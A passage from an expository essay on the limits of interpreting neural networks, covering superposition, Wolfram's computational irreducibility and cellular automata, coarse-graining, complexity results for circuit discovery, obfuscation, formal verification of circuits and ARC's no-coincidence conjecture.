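Another strategy is to train networks that mix their features less. In OpenAI's 2025 weight-sparse models, which had the unusually small circuits, each unit has only a few connections, so it can't easily take part in dozens of unrelated computations. Making the weights sparser also made the models less capable at a given size, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* groups this approach with designs that make the features or the attention sparse.

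Reducing overlap does not always make a network perform worse. Shi and colleagues report that Kong and colleagues (2026) split each neuron into several with fewer connections, while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On Boolean logic tasks, the neurons mixed features less and the networks became more accurate, with the largest changes where the most features had shared each neuron. Splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well as splitting them carefully. The networks were small, but the result suggests that some of the overlap comes from how engineers arrange a network's weights, which they could change.

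Parameter decomposition leaves the network unchanged and tries to split its weights, rather than its activations, into simple components that add up to the original weights. Any one input should need only a few of these components. In the most advanced versions, each component reads from one direction and writes to another. Early versions recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks that used superposition. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied an improved version to a language model with about 67 million weights.

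Their method looks for unneeded components that could be removed in any combination, which makes a spurious split less likely. When they varied the number of available components by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they used for comparison, the number of active features rose with dictionary size. We would hope to see a stable count if the components belong to the network rather than to the tool. But a deliberate search still found combinations of supposedly unneeded components whose removal changed the model's output drastically, so the decomposition is not yet faithful. The model is also tiny by current standards.

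### If features are not sparse, or not directions

The reply from compressed sensing fails if a network has more features than dimensions and many of them are active at once. Neither researchers nor the network's later layers could then recover each feature's strength from the activations alone. The later layers could still use the features in combination. For example, a layer might respond to a weighted sum of ten thousand weak clues without separating them. Researchers would need to explain the sum itself rather than recover a list of separate features. The sum might have no short description, but that would be the problem of complexity again, not a further problem caused by superposition.

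Features that are not single directions are more a problem for present tools than for understanding. In some language models, the days of the week lie around a circle in a plane, and copying a position in that plane from one prompt to another changes the model's answers to questions about days. Researchers have also found a curved shape that a model uses to count characters. A dictionary of single directions covers a shape like these with many entries, each responding to a small stretch of it. Someone who reads the entries one at a time will miss the whole shape, which is simpler than a list of its parts. There is some dispute about whether the circles are really exceptions to single directions, because twelve single-direction features that are correlated in the right way can produce a circle for the months.

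Superposition is therefore an empirical difficulty, not a barrier in principle. One method separated nearly all of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, so the general claim that no method can separate overlapping features is false. Nobody knows how closely real networks resemble the cases in which separation works, and even how much superposition they contain is uncertain. Shi and colleagues found no study that takes a stated list of features and measures how many can be read back per dimension of a trained network. More than one feature per dimension would confirm superposition directly.

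Researchers could learn more by training language models on text with thousands of planted features, varying how common the features are, how many occur together and whether they form curves. Teams that hadn't seen the list of features would then try to recover it from the models. If better methods recovered more of the features, including more of the rare ones, the failures of today's dictionaries would be weak evidence about the limits of understanding. The sceptic's case would be much stronger if every method kept missing features that changed the model's output when researchers altered them, even though those features were sparse and linear probes could read them once someone revealed the list.

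## Can a computation that has no shortcut still be explained?

Someone with a complete list of a network's features would still have to explain what the network does with them. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram doubts that anyone can do this in general, because he thinks trained networks rely on computations that have no shortcut.

### A row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life, a row of cells that are each on (1) or off (0). At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule's number is its list of outputs, read in binary:

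| Rule | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 128 has a shortcut. It leaves a cell on only if the cell and both its neighbours are on, so a cell is on after t steps exactly when it and the t cells on each side were on at the start. To find a cell's value after a thousand steps, we can check 2,001 cells in the starting row and skip the rows in between.

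Rule 30 seems to have no such shortcut. Starting from a single cell that is on, its first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and keeps looking random. Finding its millionth entry by running the rule takes about a trillion cell updates. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it step by step.

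Rule 30 is the standard example of an irreducible computation, but its irreducibility is still a conjecture. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to basic questions about the rule that had been open for decades, including whether finding the nth entry in the middle column takes work at least proportional to n. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives a quick way to evaluate single diagonals of the pattern once someone has worked out a suitable formula for them, but it does not establish a minimum amount of work for the middle column.

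Wolfram's argument is different from the argument that networks are incompressible. Rule 30 can be written on one line, but running it takes many steps. A table of random answers has no short description, but looking up an answer takes only one step. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes its own sceptical argument, and also treats Wolfram's as a similar intuition with a different structure.

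### What Wolfram's small machines learned

*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2024) describes learning machines simple enough to draw. The main kind is a "rule array", a grid in which every cell, at every step, has its own choice between two rules. These choices act like a neural network's weights. In one task, the array had to start from a single "on" cell and produce a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps. Wolfram trained it by repeatedly flipping one choice at random and keeping the change unless it made the result worse.

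This crude method worked. It also produced arrays that computed logical functions and, after 50,000 random changes, an array that nearly computed a simple numerical function. But the successful arrays look like a mess in pictures, and each run produced a different solution. A person could solve the survival task by putting one copy of the second rule in the right place, but random changes usually didn't find this solution. For logical functions, the arrays Wolfram designed by ordinary engineering were readable but considerably larger than the trained ones.

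Wolfram concludes that training picks out some behaviour that happens to give the right results, from the enormous variety of complicated behaviour that simple programs can produce, rather than building mechanisms. He compares the outcome to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around. The stones fit, but the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those were the stones available. He argues that we could trace every step of such a computation but should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of it. He thinks machine learning would probably lose much of its power if engineers allowed only processes that people can understand.

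Wolfram allows that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", which are aspects of its behaviour that do have shortcuts. The simple laws that gases obey are an example. He expects large networks to have pockets too, but doubts that these will reveal much about how the networks process information.

Wolfram's pictures suggest that the process is irreducible, but a complicated picture can't show that it is, and he says only that we can expect it to be. Decades of study have not settled whether even rule 30 is irreducible, and it is far simpler than a rule array. The weights of the network that learned clock arithmetic would also have looked like a mess when plotted, before researchers found that it used Fourier transforms. The survival task may also be a poor guide, because it has little regularity for a learner to discover, whereas language and images are full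 of patterns.

The training method may also matter. Engineers train neural networks by nudging every weight to reduce the error, a method called steepest descent. When Wolfram tried a version of this on a survival task, starting from a uniform array, it found a solution he called "mechanical", but it got stuck on the numerical function. He also trained ordinary neural networks, including one with about 100 weights, and found plots of their internal values hard to interpret. This is weak evidence that the networks can't be understood, since researchers seldom discover a network's algorithm from such plots alone.

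Dean Ball's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay for policymakers, turns the argument into a claim about "emergent orders", which are systems that organise themselves without a designer. Ball argues that these systems, including markets, brains and neural networks, are almost always inscrutable because they arise from a long search for whatever works. But he also includes crystals, and physicists can explain quite well how atoms arrange themselves into a crystal. Ball's practical conclusion is more modest, since he expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, perhaps even very predictable, and warns only against laws that demand perfect explanations.

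### Blurring the picture

Wolfram's exception depends on coarse-graining, which means describing a system by groups of its parts and discarding the finer detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how often this works for cellular automata. Given a rule A, they looked for a way C of summarising blocks of cells, and a rule B for updating the summaries, such that

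C(A^(T·t)(a)) = B^t(C(a))

for every starting row a and every number of steps t. On the left, we run the original rule for T·t steps and then summarise. On the right, we summarise the starting row and then run the new rule for only t steps. If the two always agree, anyone who needs only the summary can ignore the detail from the beginning.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and wrote 1 for a block with all three cells on and 0 for any other block. The row of block values then follows rule 128 exactly, with one step of rule 128 for every three steps of rule 146.

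We can see why from the table of rules. Under rule 146, the patterns 001 and 100 can produce at most two neighbouring cells that are on. So three in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. Those nine cells are the block and its neighbours on either side. Rule 128's shortcut therefore applies, and a block is fully on after 300 steps exactly when the 201 blocks centred on it were all fully on at the start.

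This prediction is exact, but it leaves out most of what happens. Seven of a block's eight possible patterns count as 0. If we set each starting cell by tossing a coin, the chance that a given block is fully on after 30 steps is one in 2⁶³, so in a typical run the coarse picture soon becomes all 0s while the fine one still looks random.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. This didn't make all 240 predictable, because a coarse version can be as complicated as the original. The 16 they couldn't coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions that swap on and off. Rule 30 is the standard example of irreducibility, but rule 154 behaves simply, so failing to coarse-grain a rule isn't a reliable sign that the rule is complex. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex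 systems* (2005), they suspect that the failures reflect a lack of computing power, since their experiments suggest that almost every automaton has some coarse description at a large enough scale.

Even rule 30 has regularities of another kind. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) includes a theorem that if fair coin tosses set the starting cells, every later cell has exactly a 50% chance of being on. This is because flipping the leftmost starting cell that can influence a later cell always flips that later cell. The theorem doesn't cover the pattern that grows from a single cell, and it is still unknown whether that pattern's middle column is random.

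Rule 110 is the most important case because researchers have proved that it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. It was also the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proved irreducible. They found a perfectly predictable coarse version of it by using blocks of five cells, writing 1 for the block 01010 and 0 for every other block. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so every block is 0 after one coarse step and stays 0, which is rule 0. This coarse version predicts only that 01010 will never appear after the starting row.

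Israeli and Goldenfeld did find a less trivial example, using a universal automaton designed by Albert and Culik that has fourteen states per cell and some blank entries in its rule table. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with "stay the same", the automaton had a coarse version with four states in which nothing ever changes. This version keeps track of only three kinds of lasting structure. But the result depends on how they filled the blanks.

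A system can therefore have a shortcut for predicting a summary of its behavior even when it has none for predicting the details, as Wolfram agrees. The dispute is whether the summaries available for trained networks include anything people want to know, and no result about cellular automata can settle that.

### Explaining without predicting

Irreducibility limits prediction, and it limits explanation only if an explanation has to be a way of predicting. A programmer can explain every part of a program that searches for large primes and still have to run it to learn which prime it will find. Rule 110, the elementary rule with a proof of irreducibility, is a better example because people understand it well enough to program it. Its patterns include several types of "particle" that move and collide, and Israeli and Goldenfeld note that the particles' behaviour makes universal computation possible.

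If we ask why the millionth entry in rule 30's middle column has its value, the only answer may be a list of a trillion cell updates, which is as unhelpful as Putnam's atom-by-atom account of the cube. Some irreducible processes have parts with recognisable jobs, but for others such a list may be the only explanation. To find out which kind a network is, researchers have to look for such parts.

Irreducibility is about how the computation needed for an answer grows as a process runs for longer, but a single pass through a neural network has a fixed length. A network with 100 layers takes an input through 100 stages and stops. Nobody needs a shortcut for this, because a computer can finish it in a fraction of a second. Researchers lack a description of the stages in between, and the absence of a shortcut doesn't rule one out. Wolfram observes that his rule arrays are like a single pass, since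 data goes through each position once. He contrasts them with ordinary cellular automata, which apply one rule over and over, like a network that runs in a loop. His best examples of irreducibility are ordinary cellular automata, so they are a different kind of machine from the arrays he trained.

His argument has more force for a language model that writes text, because the model does run in a loop. If a model with 100 layers writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the answer can depend on a million stages in sequence, and the number has no fixed limit. Researchers could understand a single pass very well and still be unable to predict the model's answer.

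This argument is strongest for a system that acts in the world. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, argues that we must then predict the AI together with its surroundings, and that the most efficient way to do so is to run the AI in that exact environment. The essay relies on a comparison with ecology, where nobody can reliably predict what an invasive species will do. It says that coarse models can make robust predictions, but only narrow ones. For instance, Fisher's principle correctly predicts that most species that reproduce sexually have about as many sons as daughters, but it doesn't predict their other traits.

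One commenter on the essay objected that the same argument would apply to people, who are presumably as irreducible as any AI, yet we predict a great deal about them from their goals, habits and knowledge. Another pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of the game-playing program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. These replies are persuasive about systems that reliably reach their goals, but less reassuring about rare failures, which may depend on the details that a coarse model leaves out. The ecologists quoted in the essay also say that people can often explain a complex system's behaviour in hindsight, so engineers might be able to diagnose and fix even an irreducible failure.

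Facts like Rule 110's trivial regularity would help with safety. Checking the 128 possible patterns of seven cells is enough to prove that the rule never produces 01010, however long it runs. If engineers could prove that a single pass through a network never produces a certain kind of output, whatever the input, the guarantee would also hold when the network runs in a loop, even though they could not predict what the model would write.

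### Laws of training

Researchers have already found some coarse regularities in neural networks, mostly in how the networks learn. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". Like the physics of gases, it describes totals and averages rather than individual parts.

The best-known regularities are scaling laws. Within a family of models, error on new data falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as the model, its training data or its computing power grows. Nobody can yet reliably calculate in advance how steep the curve will be for a realistic model.

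Another regularity has a partial explanation. Suppose the error depends on a single weight w as ½sw², where s measures how sharply the error curves. Steepest descent with step size η then changes w to

w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

If s is greater than 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, so w jumps past the minimum and lands further away each time. Training doesn't necessarily fail when the curvature passes this limit. When each step uses the whole training set, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and hovers there. Theorists have shown how the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down.

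Engineers can now use laws like these to set up networks so that the best step size for a small model also works for a much larger one, which saves expensive trial and error. The laws also refute the claim that training is too complicated to have any.

They explain much less about what a trained network computes. Two networks can have the same error but use different algorithms, as the two exclusive-or networks do. Wolfram accepts that training curves are smooth, and compares such collective behaviour to an EEG, a recording of the brain's overall electrical activity. Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They want it to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology.

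In a few cases the theory does describe the network's internals. When an image classifier has finished training, the activations in its last hidden layer tend to form one tight cluster per category, with the centres of the clusters evenly spaced. This describes how the network represents the categories once it has separated them, but not how it tells a cat from a dog. Theorists have also built solvable models of networks that learn clock arithmetic. A theory that predicted which algorithm training will produce on other tasks would provide much more of what sceptics say is missing.

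### Testing for useful summaries

Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition suggests a test for trained networks. Researchers would choose a few high-level variables, such as the positions of the pieces on a chessboard, and read their values from an early layer. They would then use a simple model to calculate what those values should become, and compare the results with the values read from a later layer. The two should agree on new inputs, and also after researchers change the variables inside the network. A summary can pass this test by leaving out everything of interest, as rule 0 does, so researchers would also have to measure how much of the network's behaviour the variables determine.

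Wolfram's account predicts that most networks will fail this test, even when they are trained on tasks that have a simple method. Clock arithmetic is one counterexample. Researchers could use steepest descent to train networks of increasing size on hundreds of tasks with known simple solutions, and count how often they can find a summary that passes. If they usually can, his rule arrays are a poor guide to neural networks. Failing to find summaries would be weaker evidence for his view, because there might be one that nobody had tried.

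Systems that run in a loop need a further test. Researchers would develop a summary from short runs, then use it to predict an important outcome of much longer runs, such as whether an agent will finish its task or break a rule. If the predictions were no better than guesses based on how often each outcome had occurred before, running the agent might be the only way to learn what it will do.

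## Do theorems of computer science rule out understanding?

Nobody has proved that rule 30 lacks a shortcut, but computer scientists have proved that some questions about programs have no general solution, or none fast enough to use. Critics of interpretability sometimes cite these theorems as proof that nobody can fully understand a neural network.

### Rice's theorem

People who argue that a theorem rules out understanding usually cite Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever prints a zero, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

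The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose someone could always tell whether a program prints a zero. To find out whether a program M stops, they could write a new program that runs M with its printing switched off and then prints a zero. The new program prints a zero if and only if M stops, so they could decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

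But the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, and programmers often do. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, yet checking 128 patterns proves that it never produces 01010.

The theorem also depends on there being programs that might run forever, and a single pass through a network always stops. A network on a real computer stores its numbers with finite precision. If its input also has a maximum length, there are only finitely many inputs, and in principle someone could test them all. Rice's theorem becomes relevant for a model that writes in a loop and has unlimited storage, but it is equally relevant to ordinary software.

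Testing a network on every possible input is impossible in practice. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, inputs of ten tokens. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would take about 200 billion times the age of the universe to finish. A useful theorem about understanding networks therefore has to address how much work understanding them takes.

### Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check

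Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. They call the class of such problems P.

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any choice of values makes a formula true, where the formula consists of yes-or-no variables joined by AND, OR and NOT. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for it. Trying every choice for 300 variables would take 2³⁰⁰ attempts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but checking a proposed choice is quick. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer has a proof that is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would provide a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete. Most computer scientists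 believe that no NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm, which is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

To prove that another problem is NP-hard, researchers use a reduction, which is a quick recipe for turning every case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one with the same answer. For example, we can turn satisfiability into a question about networks. Take the formula

(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b)

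and build a network with one hidden unit per bracket:

h₁ = max(0, 1 − a − b)
h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
y = max(0, 1 − h₁ − h₂)

Each hidden unit is 1 when its bracket is false and 0 when it is true, so the output is 1 only when both brackets are true. The same recipe works for any number of variables and brackets. Anyone who could quickly tell whether such a network ever outputs 1 could therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

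An engineer who wants to know whether a network ever produces a dangerous output is asking the same kind of question. But the proof uses networks built to encode a puzzle. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how hard the question is for trained networks.

### Which circuits are hard to find

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) uses reductions to study the questions researchers ask about circuits. Its results are for plain layered networks, which are also components of language models. One of its main concepts is the sufficient circuit, a set of units that gives the same output as the whole network when all the others are removed. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so the hard part is finding a small circuit. A network with 1,000 units has about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 units.

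They separate local questions, about a known list of inputs, from global ones, about every possible input:

| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u units? | NP-complete | Harder still |
| Can removing at most u units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can forcing at most u units to a set value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
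| Can copying the activations of at most k units from one input to another carry the output over? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most k units include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Which units respond to one concept and not another? | Easy | Open in 2025 |
| Which circuit is sufficient and has at least one unit it can't lose? | Easy | Open in 2025 |

The five hard questions are also difficult to approximate. No fast method, even one that uses random guessing, can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or within whatever percentage the user chooses. This is true even for shallow networks. Explaining a decision by its inputs is just as difficult. Finding a few input values that force the decision, whatever the other inputs are, is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

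The last row of the table describes a quasi-minimal circuit, an idea similar to one in Ramaswamy's earlier theorem about experiments on neural circuits. If the network works with all of its units and fails with none, then for any ordering of the units there is a number k such that the first k units are sufficient and the first k − 1 are not. A binary search, which halves the range with each test, can find such a k among a million units in about 20 tests. But the circuit might still contain 900,000 units, with only one of them known to be essential.

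Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, have a neat example of how much this matters. Six units feed an output that reports whether an odd number of them are on. The units are:

- v₁: input x₂
- v₂ and v₃: both input x₁
- v₄ and v₅: both the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂
- v₆: always 0

Duplicates cancel, so the network just outputs x₂. These circuits all do the same:

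| Circuit | What can't be removed |
|---|---|
| v₁ to v₅ | At least one unit |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Any single unit |
| v₂, v₄ | Any unit or group of units |
| v₁ | Anything, and no working circuit is smaller |

A researcher who removed units one at a time could stop with v₁, v₂ and v₃ left, since removing any one of them breaks the circuit. They would miss that the circuit still works if v₂ and v₃ are removed together.

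### Known inputs and all inputs

Local questions about sufficient circuits are NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it on the listed inputs, so researchers can translate these questions into satisfiability problems and use the excellent software that exists for solving them. Checking a circuit for a global question is hard, because it means ruling out a disagreement between the circuit and the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global version belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be strictly harder than NP, so the same translation isn't available.

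Adolfi and colleagues use this gap to explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on test examples but not elsewhere. One popular program removes components one at a time, making each removal permanent if it hardly changes the model's behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it can't solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. We should therefore expect its circuits to match the model on the test examples, contain unnecessary parts and fail on some other inputs. Researchers have seen all three.

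This account fits the evidence, but so does a simpler one. Anyone who fits a circuit to a small set of examples risks fitting the quirks of those examples, and this would be true even if finding circuits were easy.

### Is P ≠ NP still a conjecture?

These hardness results rule out fast algorithms only if P ≠ NP, and a few need somewhat stronger assumptions. If P = NP, even the global questions have polynomial-time algorithms. Whether P = NP was still an open question on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about unpublished AI results.

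That week, Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, each with a version that a computer can check. The statement concerns the permanent, a sum of products of entries in a square table of numbers. As Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explains, the result is that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with only polynomially many operations. This doesn't settle P versus NP. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) points out that such a circuit has to produce the right formula for all numbers, whereas an ordinary computer can manipulate 0s and 1s in any way, so it has far more possible shortcuts.

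### Programs scrambled on purpose

Cryptographers have tried to build obfuscators, which rewrite a program so that it does the same job but its code is very hard to understand. Ideally, someone with the rewritten code could learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by trying inputs and reading the outputs.

In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that for some programs, having the code reveals more than testing does, however well an obfuscator scrambles it. Their proof uses two programs. The first prints a password only if someone enters a secret number. The second takes a program as input and reports whether that program would print the password when given the secret number. Someone who can only test the two programs will almost certainly learn nothing from either. But someone who has the code, even scrambled, can run the second program on the first, and it will report yes.

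Cryptographers turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. Researchers proposed the first general construction in 2013, and others later based one on well-studied assumptions. The exclusive-or network that counts its inputs and the one that compares them agree whenever the inputs are 0 or 1. If someone turned them into equally long programs for those inputs and scrambled one, an efficient observer couldn't tell which of the two algorithms it originally used.

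ARC notes that most cryptographers believe this kind of obfuscation is possible, and that it would make the standard analysis of a model's weights hopeless in the worst case. ARC also says it hides everything except a program's inputs and outputs, which is a stronger property than the definition requires. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) similarly note in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that cryptography can conceal an AI model's workings in the worst case.

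Obfuscation is a serious problem for anyone who argues that full access to a network must be enough to understand it. But it relies on unproven assumptions, known constructions are far too slow for large programs, and people can still test what an obfuscated program does. It also can't hide the original program from someone who saw it before it was scrambled. ARC therefore hopes to watch networks during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms.

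### Are trained networks among the hard cases?

Nobody deliberately scrambles a network during ordinary training or wires it up to encode a puzzle, so an optimist can reply that trained networks are much easier to understand than the worst cases. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far counts against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another and produce unfaithful circuits.

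That evidence is weak, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Worst-case results also don't show that the cases people need to solve are hard. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve enormous formulas that come from checking computer chips. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete.

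Understanding also doesn't require the smallest circuit. A doctor can explain how the heart pumps blood without proving that no smaller set of tissues could do it. A circuit with a few unnecessary parts may still be a good explanation, as long as it is small enough to follow.

Hadad and colleagues provide some direct evidence about trained networks. They join a network and a proposed circuit so that both receive the same input, then ask a program called a verifier whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a chosen amount. The verifier covers every input in a small region around known images, including infinitely many that nobody has tested. They compared this method with the usual one of checking only sample images:

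| Images | Circuit size, samples | Circuits that stayed faithful, samples | Circuit size, verifier | Time per circuit, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Airport taxiways | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sizes are given in units for the digits and in filters, which are groups of units, for the other images. All the circuits from the verifier stayed faithful throughout their regions. They were only slightly larger than the others, so the main drawback was the time needed to find them, since the usual method took less than a second. The verifier's guarantee is stronger than a local test but far from global, because it covers only small changes to known images.

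Hadad and colleagues also looked for the smallest possible circuits. They searched for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. Suppose the blocking sets are {A}, {B, C} and {C, D}. Every faithful circuit then needs at least two components, because no single component belongs to all three sets. If A and C are faithful together, no smaller circuit exists. Finding the smallest selection that covers every blocking set is itself NP-hard, but existing software often does it quickly. In some runs, they found faithful circuits that matched the minimum size, even though they searched only for blocking sets of up to three components.

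So some trained networks are not among the hard cases, at least for faithfulness near known inputs. But these were small image classifiers, and verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models.

Other guarantees cover the search for a circuit. Replacing a few examples with similar ones can change which circuit a method finds. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) therefore run the method many times, deleting examples at random each time, and keep only the components that it chooses in nearly every run. If each example has a 90% chance of deletion and a component must appear in more than 95% of runs, their formula guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that up to five changes to the examples won't affect the decision to include it.

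On language tasks with GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with the same or better accuracy. In vision models, their accuracy was up to 56% higher on altered or unusual images. This is good evidence that ordinary circuits partly reflect which examples happened to be chosen, as the simpler account of interpretability illusions predicts. But a stable circuit can still be unfaithful, and the guarantee doesn't cover what the network does on new inputs. Compact proofs do cover every input of a stated kind, though so far only for very small networks.

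### A reason for every outrageous coincidence

Explanations might always exist, even if they are hard to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of about 10%, we would expect someone to be able to explain why. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture.

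The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates in which every step can be undone. Each one turns 3n bits into 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with that ending, and a random output has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of having it too, so the probability that it never happens is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

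For n = 10, there are about a million such inputs. We would expect about 1,000 of them to give outputs with the same ending, and the chance that none do is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have this property for a reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns all the final zeros into ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a hint, and that meets two conditions:

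- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short hint makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

The hint acts as an explanation. It doesn't have to be a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. If we changed 99% to 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts think is false. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC researchers say that they also think NP = coNP is false, and that many theoretical computer scientists doubt even the 99% version.

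One commenter cited Wolfram to argue that most truths about simple programs have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC replied that a program running for exactly 100 steps isn't surprising, because we should expect a few among many programs to do so. But the property in the conjecture is so unlikely that we shouldn't expect any circuit to have it by chance. In ARC's experiments, the small reversible circuits that had the property had it for obvious reasons. This is encouraging, but larger circuits might have it for reasons that are much harder to express.

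ARC first proved a simpler version, about graphs with surprisingly many triangles. Others extended the result to permanents, which shows that a quantity can be very hard to compute and still have a short explanation when its value is surprising. ARC thought these cases were too simple to reveal much about neural networks, so it moved on to circuits.

Later work has developed the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with one extra assumption, it implies much stronger versions of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for neural networks. It requires random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Units that replace negative values with zero don't meet this requirement, because their activations are never negative and so tend to be similar for different inputs. In a very wide layer of such units, two inputs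 with a correlation of 0 end up with a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, and further layers push it towards 1. Subtracting the average activation, about 0.40, from each unit's activation prevents this. The rare property in this version is that no input in a chosen set makes all the outputs negative.

If the conjecture is true, Dunbar and Aaronson would take it as evidence that rare behaviour leaves structure that interpretability can detect. If it is false, they would expect some circuits inside AI models to be inscrutable. Both inferences have a gap, because the conjecture is about random circuits and networks, not trained ones. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that a hint exists, and finding it might take far too long. The hints would also be for algorithms rather than people, like the other explanations that ARC looks for. In its later update, ARC admits that it doesn't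 fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding and using this kind of structure, and says that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

### Measuring how hard trained networks are

To test whether trained networks are as hard to analyze as the worst cases in the hardness theorems, researchers could train networks of increasing size on the same tasks and use exact solvers to find the smallest faithful circuit in each. They would measure how solving time grows with network size, then repeat the test on untrained networks and on networks that encode satisfiability puzzles. If the time grew slowly for trained networks and exponentially for the puzzles, the theorems would be correct but mostly irrelevant to trained networks. If it grew exponentially for trained networks too, even with much better solvers, researchers would have to give up on finding the smallest circuits in large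 models. They would then need to know whether the circuits they can find quickly are small enough to understand and faithful on new inputs.

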